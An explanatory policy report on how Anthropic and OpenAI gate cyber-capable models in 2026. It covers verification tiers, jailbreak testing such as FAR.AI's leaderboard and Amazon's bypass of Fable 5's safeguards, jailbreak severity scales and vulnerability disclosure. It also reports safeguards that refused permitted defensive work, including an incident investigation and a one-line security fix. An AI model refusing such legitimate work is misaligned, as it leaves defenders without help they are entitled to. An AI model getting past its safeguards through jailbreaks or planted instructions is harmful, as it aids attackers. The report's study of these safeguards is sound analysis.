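Anthropic first gave access to chosen partners and later moved towards verifying users. Until October, its Cyber Verification Program covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. When Anthropic merged the programme with Glasswing, it added the Mythos models and set up three levels of access.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested the new tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, five times each at every access level. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. That 68% success rate is close to the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders*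 (2026) reports for the model without safeguards.

The result suggests that the tiers separate defensive from offensive work, though not perfectly, since someone with only Defense Access could have completed four attacks. It also shows how important vetting for Red Team Access is, because a dishonest user who obtained it would have met no resistance in this test.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these conditions:

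| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
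| Approved users | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Photo ID for individuals, business details for organisations, and a description of the work | In-house teams: proof of a security programme, prior authorisation for tests, and certificates, published work or a redacted report. Testing firms: a recognised credential, such as a recent CVE credit | Proof of authority to test such systems, and details of the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
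| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, weekly key replacement, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None set |
| Always banned | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

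From 15 December, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant login, which uses methods, such as a hardware key, that a fake website can't capture. It also no longer allows long-lived API keys. An API key is a code that lets a program use an account, so anyone who copies it can use the account too.

Applicants for a higher tier can use a lower tier they qualify for while they wait. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

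### Access to the output only

A developer can also give people a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic made Mythos 5 available this way on 21 August through Claude Security, its product for scanning code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A customer selects code for the model to search and gets a list of flaws, each with its type and severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. Customers make the fixes in a separate tool that runs only the models they already had access to, and a person must approve every patch.

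Anthropic reasons that the riskiest misuse happens when someone can steer the model. A customer who receives a patch can't ask the model for an exploit, point it at another company's network or type in a jailbreak. Anthropic has been working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way, so that a hospital could receive an alert or a patch through software it already uses. This suits organisations that lack the staff to supervise a powerful model.

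Some risk remains, because a list of unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the scan for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own account. A dishonest customer could scan the copy, keep the findings and use an unrestricted model to write the exploits. They could also hide instructions in the text the model reads. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task, but does not describe them.

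Some security work also requires a conversation with the model. A team investigating a break-in has to ask a new question after each answer, so a fixed list of findings won't help much. Suppliers still need direct access to build the products, so they must be vetted instead of customers such as hospitals. Anthropic therefore approves each service or product separately. It accepts services in which the supplier's staff run the model and check what the customer receives, and defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model freely.

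OpenAI similarly lets approved partners put its cyber models into security products and managed services, though ordinary Daybreak customers may not pass their access on to anyone else.

### What an identity check can establish

Verifying a user's identity doesn't show what they intend to do. OpenAI acknowledged in February that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a maintainer or an attacker. In its own example from May, the user of GPT-5.5-Cyber gave an internet address but no evidence of permission to attack it. The account's approval was the only sign in the exchange that the request was legitimate.

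Identity checks probably deter ordinary criminals, who would be giving their names to a company that can report them. They should work less well against a foreign intelligence service, which can set up a real business. A small testing firm without a recognised credential can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent client reference or redacted report. A patient state could arrange all of that, and Anthropic can't demand much more without excluding honest small firms.

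Thieves can also take over honest users' accounts. Both companies tightened their login rules during the year, and from September OpenAI required hardware keys for all individual accounts in Daybreak. GPT-6 Cyber accepts automated requests only from approved networks by default, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These controls make a stolen password less useful, but they don't prevent an authorised employee from sharing results or working for someone else. Anthropic's small user limits reduce that risk in the higher tiers, but on its Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation and the administrator can't restrict it to security staff.

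Neither check is sufficient, so both companies also monitor what approved users do. This requires access to users' data. A security team's conversations with a model may contain details of unfixed flaws, so a developer that stores conversations from many companies holds information that attackers would like to steal. Anthropic requires its users to accept data retention, with an exemption for organisations that already had one for its Mythos or Fable models. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this was not yet generally available at the start of December. OpenAI requires separate approval for an exemption from retention.

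Strict checks would be easier to defend if approved users could then work without interruption. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work in every tier, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. In August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

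After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company tried to reverse-engineer the attack with Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attempted exploit. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. An organisation under attack can't wait two days for approval, so it would have to apply before it needs access.

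Unverified users also run into blocks on much simpler work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they work on. It found a mistake that one line of code would fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic says its general models can patch known problems without special approval, so the block was probably a false alarm. The engineer objected to waiting days for permission, sending a passport and giving up control of data, and pointed out that criminals can use models with no safeguards.

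Cases like these show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The published tests measure how models respond to advanced or offensive requests, so they provide little evidence of how often safeguards interrupt ordinary defensive work.

### Who is left out

Independent researchers have a strong case against the rules in late 2026, because neither company let individuals apply for its offensive tier. In August, OpenAI described Red as available to approved individuals as well as organisations. By 30 November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red access as an exception.

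Excluding individual researchers from Red Team Access directly affects coordinated disclosure. CNCF asks anyone reporting a flaw to supply a tested exploit, and many independent researchers work by submitting such reports. Anthropic's Defense Access covers checking that a flaw is real, which may be enough for a simple proof of concept, but Anthropic lists exploit development only under Red Team Access. A researcher working alone can't get that access without forming or joining an organisation, even if they have a better record of finding flaws than a company that could apply.

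The developers' reason for the rule is that an organisation can provide managed devices, background checks and a second person to authorise each test, which one person working at home usually can't. But a record of responsibly reported flaws is harder to fake than most credentials, and Anthropic already accepts a recent CVE credit from testing firms. It could accept the same evidence from individuals and limit them to particular software.

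Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French report from July, describes security researchers switching from the restricted models to open-weight ones, including Chinese ones. If many do so, the American companies will see less of researchers' work, and the monitoring that justifies their programmes will cover fewer people. In November, researchers also complained that the limits on Blue left them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards stripped out. Whether they are right depends on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones.

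Small maintainers have an easier route to approval. They can apply individually for Defense Access or Blue, and both allow them to check reports and write patches, which is often their main need. Cost may be the greater obstacle. On Anthropic's cheapest eligible plan, they can use Mythos only by paying for extra usage. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for open-source maintainers, community banks, non-profits, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The subsidy meets a real need, but like Anthropic's credits, it doesn't pay for anyone's time, and six months is short for an organisation that still has to find someone to run the tool.

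### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) made the political objection to gated access in June. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also need access to models, and Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it. Both have an interest in the outcome because they sell security tools themselves. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue.

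OpenAI answers that objective criteria limit its discretion. This is convincing for a basic identity check, which a bank clerk and a famous researcher can both pass, but less so for the rest of the process. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement about importance and is likely to favour large companies. OpenAI's earlier access rules show that it had the same criterion in June. Even paying customers are not guaranteed approval.

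Anthropic publishes more detailed requirements, so applicants for Red Team Access can at least see what to prepare. But meeting them does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its rules allow reapplication but provide no appeal to anyone outside the company.

The US government also takes part in the review for Specialized Access, but Anthropic does not say what criteria the government uses or whether it has a veto. Involving a government makes sense because officials may know that a plausible testing firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, and because a mistake with a power grid or an interbank payment system could hurt many people who never agreed to the risk.

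The arrangement is harder to justify to another country. A European grid operator that wants this tier must show that it is authorized to test its own systems and explain why Red Team Access isn't enough. If US officials see the application, they learn how a foreign operator plans to attack its own grid in testing, and they may also influence whether it gets the tool. Most operators can avoid this problem, since Anthropic expects Defense Access to meet their needs, but those with the most sensitive systems are the most likely to need more.

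Chatham House criticised some countries' lack of access. Allies have so far had better access, including NATO and ENISA, which are Glasswing members. OpenAI now has a separate application form for governments and, under its published rules, evaluates applicants itself.

Access through OpenAI still depends on the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies, so an order like the one in June against two Anthropic models could cut off an allied government's access to a model even if that government had passed every identity check.

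## The case for testing safeguards jointly across companies

Identity checks control who gets a model with relaxed safeguards. Anyone who fails the checks can still use the general version, so its safeguards have to block dangerous requests. Even if they do, that person can take the same requests to another company's model.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested how well this would work. In July 2026 it ran the same attacks against four leading models, combining more than 60 jailbreak techniques that were already public. Each model faced 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

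| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

### Why test together

Supporters of joint testing point out that companies build their models in similar ways, so a jailbreak that works on one often works on others. But each company sees only the attacks on its own models. Its testers also know what the safeguards are supposed to catch, so they may not think of what an outsider would try. Outsiders can find what they missed, as AISI did with GPT-5.5.

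FAR.AI's results support part of this argument. The attacks that broke Grok and Gemini failed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so companies don't always share a weakness. But Anthropic and OpenAI evidently knew how to stop techniques that still worked elsewhere, and could have told the other companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the ecosystem's security depends greatly on the least secure leading models that attackers can reach. If so, Anthropic could double its spending on safeguards and barely hinder a criminal who is willing to use Grok. The extra spending makes more difference when Claude is much better than Grok at what the criminal wants to do.

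A count of zero doesn't mean that a model is unbreakable. FAR.AI used known techniques, and a skilled attacker can invent new ones.

### Who does the testing

People use "joint testing" for several practices that catch different problems.

A developer that brings in outside testers before release can fix the weaknesses they find before any attacker sees the model. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities provide for assessments with external researchers. But a developer that picks the testers can also decide how long they get and what they may publish. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the companies as of mid-November. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the written policies of twelve developers and found independent oversight largely absent.

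Other outsiders test models after release and decide for themselves what to publish. The security company Gray Swan runs its own tests on new models and publishes every result. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models by December. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt got past the safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time and those on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time. Published comparisons embarrass the company that does worst, which may get a weakness fixed faster than a private warning would.

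One AI company can also test another's model. A competitor has skilled staff and knows from its own products where safeguards tend to fail. But it may also benefit from a damaging result, so others have to consider whether it exaggerated. The most consequential case of 2026 began with a finding by Amazon researchers about Anthropic's Fable 5.

Government testers, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), don't sell models and may know from intelligence what attackers are trying. Each is also part of a government that can restrict a model if it dislikes the result.

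Finally, companies can tell each other what they have found. This takes little effort, and each company can try a reported jailbreak on its own models without giving a rival access to them. But attackers may already have used a jailbreak by the time a company reports it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs the main channel for sharing such findings between companies. Its director told Congress in June that all six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, had joined its voluntary information-sharing agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

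The members signed the agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- vulnerabilities in AI models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, and information about who is behind these attempts;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or help develop biological weapons.

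In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information of all three kinds. Its *Progress Update* mentions "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, and describes joint work on how models should answer dual-use questions about cybersecurity and biology. The forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers.

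Outsiders can't check much of this. The update doesn't report how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly they shared them, or any safeguard that a company changed as a result. Outsiders also can't tell whether a member withheld its most embarrassing findings. Some secrecy is necessary because a public library of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the forum could still publish totals and response times without describing any techniques.

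FAR.AI's results are one of the few outside clues to how well the agreement works, and they are not encouraging. xAI was not a member in June, which might help explain Grok's result. But Google had been a member throughout, and 16 months after the agreement FAR.AI still found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro using public techniques. Google didn't need a confidential channel to learn about those. Sharing a jailbreak helps only if the recipient acts on it, and Google may have been unwilling to accept the extra cost and false alarms of stronger safeguards, or slow to add them to that model.

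Independent researchers have had fewer ways to warn several companies at once. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks entirely from their flaw-reporting programmes. In the summer, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

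### Competition law and trade secrets

Competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves. Warning another company about a jailbreak is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but agreeing that nobody will release a model until everyone has fixed the jailbreak could, because it would delay products that customers might otherwise have bought. The forum says its sharing system ensures compliance with antitrust law, but it doesn't publish the rules that members follow.

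Companies also limit what they share to protect trade secrets. A detailed report on a jailbreak can show a rival how a safeguard works and what the model can do without it. Thorough testing requires more access, because testers learn most when they can compare the protected model with an unprotected one. Few companies would want to give a competitor an unprotected version of their best model.

Meserole told Congress that companies needed clear guidance on which security information they could share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they voluntarily gave to an agency might become public. Export control turned out to be the more urgent problem, because eight days after his testimony the government used it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5.

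### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's safeguards as the strongest the company had ever applied, and reports that the company doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

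By 12 June, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report, though Anthropic does not say how. Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI, but it is also a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude through its cloud service.

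On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's summary, notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

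Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It tried the same tasks on other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

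As a deliberate safety margin, the classifiers in those safeguards block ambiguous requests and many that are probably innocent, as well as clearly harmful ones, so a jailbreak can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

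Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little new help. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the jailbreak was minor. The government has not published a comparably detailed account, and Anthropic complained at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the order. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledged that Techzine knew very little about the specifics. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, treats the finding as more serious, describing it as information about how to conduct a cyberattack. The newsletter's publisher disclosed a tie to Amazon's board.

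Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. On 26 June the government let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had made "significant progress". Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

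The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic has not published the number of attempts behind it. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic argues that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to suspend the model for 18 days.

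The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* gives the same dates. Some users then complained that the model refused basic biology questions and more of their coding work. Anthropic had acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

Outside testing worked in this case. Amazon found something that Anthropic's enlarged team had missed, and Anthropic blocked it within three weeks. But a developer whose best model was taken off the market because of a partner's finding has a reason to give partners less access next time. A company that finds a flaw in a rival's safeguards must now consider that reporting it could shut down the rival's product, and that people may suspect this was the aim. The order also barred foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff from using the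 model while the company was trying to fix it.

### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that the two sides had no agreed measure of a jailbreak's severity. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that people know which to fix first. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it said it was drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

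Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreaks at the start of July, which Mitchell (2026) reported on the 3rd in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware describes the two as strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the forum's version. All four companies that Anthropic named, including itself, belong to the forum.

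| What the score measures | Anthropic's draft, July | Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0, November |
|---|---|---|
| Help gained over existing tools | Zero ends the scoring. The top score is for expert-level output with severe consequences | Zero means no improvement on existing tools. Three means the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability | Zero for one specific action or target, three for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
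| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | Zero if experts must steer the model, three if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | Zero if it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment, three if anyone can look it up |
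| Final rating | Five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) | Low to critical |

Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a minimum level. Reviewers may not lower it, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Anthropic's draft accounts for repeatability in its scores for ease of use and help gained, not in a separate score. A jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower for ease of use. If the model produces a mixture of good and useless answers, the jailbreak also scores lower for help gained, because the attacker needs the expertise to tell them apart.

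The most important choice in both frameworks is to measure harm against what attackers can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring this way makes sense when a company has to decide what to fix first. But as open-weight models improve, more jailbreaks will score zero without becoming any less harmful. The forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still do harm.

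The choice of comparison can also decide the result. Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did in the Amazon finding. If so, the finding would probably have scored zero and counted as informational. An official who doubted that account would have scored it higher under the same rules. A common scale can make it easier to see where the two sides disagree, but someone independent still has to run the comparison.

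Neither framework appears to count how many companies' models a jailbreak affects, although that number matters a great deal to the case for joint testing. A rival scale from 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, does include it. The scale, set out in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with 25% of the score based on the share of tested vendors affected and 15% on the share of tested models. The rest depends equally on how many subjects the jailbreak works for and how dangerous the answers are. Other things being equal, a jailbreak that works on all five of five tested vendors scores two points more than one that works on only one of them. A company could use these scores to decide which findings to share with its competitors first.

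As of early December, there were no reports of a company or government using the forum's framework to make decisions. The forum advised against relying on version 1.0 yet. Kumari wrote in *Explained* that the forum was still testing the framework on different jailbreaks and accepting comments until 21 December.

### Testing before release

The US government set out a plan for testing new models ten days before it restricted Fable 5. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give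 the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with it to choose which trusted partners get the model next.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, which may be well before general release, though news reports usually describe them as coming before release. The order concerns what models can do, and its section on new models doesn't mention testing safeguards or jailbreaks. Anthropic went further on 30 June, when it promised designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and the safeguards that protect them. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government tests, and assign technical staff to work with the testers.

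The order does not bind developers. It rules out using the relevant section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, and nobody can enforce the order in court against the government. But the law firm Ropes & Gray observed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order, though voluntary in form, builds significant institutions. The Fable 5 suspension also gave developers a strong reason to cooperate, because it showed that the government could use export controls against a model that worried it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that the companies decided resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before releasing it widely.

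The administration finalised the framework by 3 August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a developer has to release a review's results or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted Astra for review.

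Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy on the grounds that the reviews give the government early notice of new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy accepts that some of the tests should be classified but argues that the thresholds needn't be. Export rules have long stated publicly the encryption strength or processor performance at which controls apply, while the government keeps its methods secret. Developers could likewise know which capabilities trigger a review without seeing the test questions.

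Secrecy also favours large companies. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A small developer can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know the standard, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had already discussed the framework with the White House.

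Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have a separate voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The published terms do not require the auditor to test a model before release or to share a jailbreak with the other five companies.

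Anthropic wants Congress to turn such promises into strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, but as of 1 December it was still unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

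## The case for shared disclosure channels

Vetting and safeguards make it harder for attackers to find flaws with the best models, but a flaw that a defender has already found stays dangerous until the maintainer learns of it and repairs it. Maintainers of popular open-source projects now receive repeated reports of the same flaw.

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports his complaint along with figures from OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. OpenSSL's team used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was getting roughly 70.

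### The argument for one channel

Companies that scan the same library with similar models will find many of the same flaws, and each will describe them in its own words. The maintainer then has to read every report to find out which ones describe the same flaw.

The finders may also write conflicting patches, which the Linux Foundation (2026) says has happened. Suppose one company fixes a flaw by rejecting input that is too long, and another by cutting it short. Both versions are safe, but they behave differently, and each company has to reapply its change whenever the library is updated. If the maintainer publishes a third fix, outsiders will struggle to tell which copies are still vulnerable.

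If five companies know about the same flaw and set different disclosure deadlines, the shortest deadline determines when attackers learn of it, whether or not the maintainer is ready.

A single trusted channel could compare reports and pass on only one of each. It could also rank them, test a patch with the maintainer and agree on one publication date. The channel has to take over some of the triage and patching because removing duplicates would not be enough by itself. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of a new shared body called Akrites, estimated in August that 30% of the reports it had received were duplicates. If the same were true of OpenSSL's 70 messages, the team would still have 49 to deal with, more than five times the old number.

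Even a single finder can report the same flaw more than once. In November, Anthropic (2026) lowered its count of reported flaws, mainly because many of its reports turned out to be duplicates.

### From a model's finding to a public record

Anthropic had a process for reporting flaws before the shared bodies existed, and it has published how the process works. Claude searches open-source code and produces candidates, which are unchecked crashes or suspected flaws. Anthropic passes some of them to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic (2026) calls this human review the bottleneck on its disclosure dashboard. It also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside review, including when maintainers ask for them.

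Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out what a maintainer can expect. Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI model and includes a candidate patch where it has one. It tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of findings, and usually accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. The policy, last updated in March, has these deadlines:

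| Situation | What Anthropic aims to do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary report | Share details publicly after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first |
| Maintainer is making progress as the 90 days run out | Allow 14 more days on request |
| Attackers are already exploiting a critical flaw | Seek a patch or other protection within 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension |
| Maintainer has not replied after 30 days | Take the flaw to an outside coordinator, and publish when the deadline passes |
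| Patch is available | Wait 45 days before publishing full technical details |

The 45 days give users time to install the patch. Anthropic may shorten the wait if the details are already public or would help stop an attack, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, complained in June that the policy contradicts itself. Sharing details as soon as a patch is out does seem to conflict with waiting 45 days. The two rules are compatible if Anthropic means to give a short notice first and the full explanation later, but the policy doesn't state this. VulnCheck also counted ten findings that Anthropic still hadn't disclosed after the 90-day deadline. The deadline is meant to pressure slow maintainers, and it puts less pressure on them if the finder misses it too.

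Pacing also has a drawback. If the 90 days start when the maintainer gets the report, as is usual, a flaw that Anthropic holds back to avoid overloading a project has no deadline until Anthropic reports it.

### How the hashes work

Anthropic wants to show what it has found, but naming the affected projects would direct attackers to them, so its public ledger lists a commitment hash for each finding. The hash comes from SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a text of any length into 128 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to recover the text from the hash or to write a second text that matches it.

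Suppose Claude finds a flaw in a fictional program called TinyZip, and the report, much shortened, reads:

`{"bug_class":"oob-write","location":"unpack.c:88","project":"tinyzip","severity":"high"}`

Anthropic runs this line through the formula, publishes only the resulting hash, and sends the report privately to TinyZip's maintainer. When the disclosure period ends months later, Anthropic publishes the line too. Anyone can then run it through the formula and compare the result with the hash on the ledger. If Anthropic had changed "high" to "critical" to make the finding look more impressive, the hashes would not match.

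An attacker could crack this example by trying every file and line number in TinyZip until one produced the right hash. Guessing a real report is impractical because it also includes a written description, steps to reproduce the flaw, exact times and a separate hash of the proof of concept.

Ledger entries become more detailed as disclosure proceeds. An entry from 1 November, whose hash begins 7a7d464d009b, at first showed only the hash, the date and that the maintainer had not yet been notified. Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery once it sends a report, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends.

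A matching hash shows that Anthropic didn't alter the report after publishing the hash. It doesn't show that the flaw was real, that Claude found it without help, or that Anthropic found it first. It also doesn't prove the date beside the entry, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. Proving the date would require an independent copy of the ledger from that time.

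The ledger also can't show what Anthropic left out. In theory, the company could commit to many doubtful findings, withdraw the bad ones and reveal the rest. Outsiders could count the withdrawals, because Anthropic never removes a hash, but they couldn't read a report that Anthropic withdrew without revealing.

### Letting maintainers do the triage

By October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). On 8 October the company introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings directly to maintainers who ask for them, without a human checking them first.

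Core maintainers apply through GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company favours established projects that many others depend on or that process data from strangers. A project that joins gets an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email, each explaining a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs an attacker could control and what kind of patch they want. They can also pause the reports or go back to receiving only checked reports.

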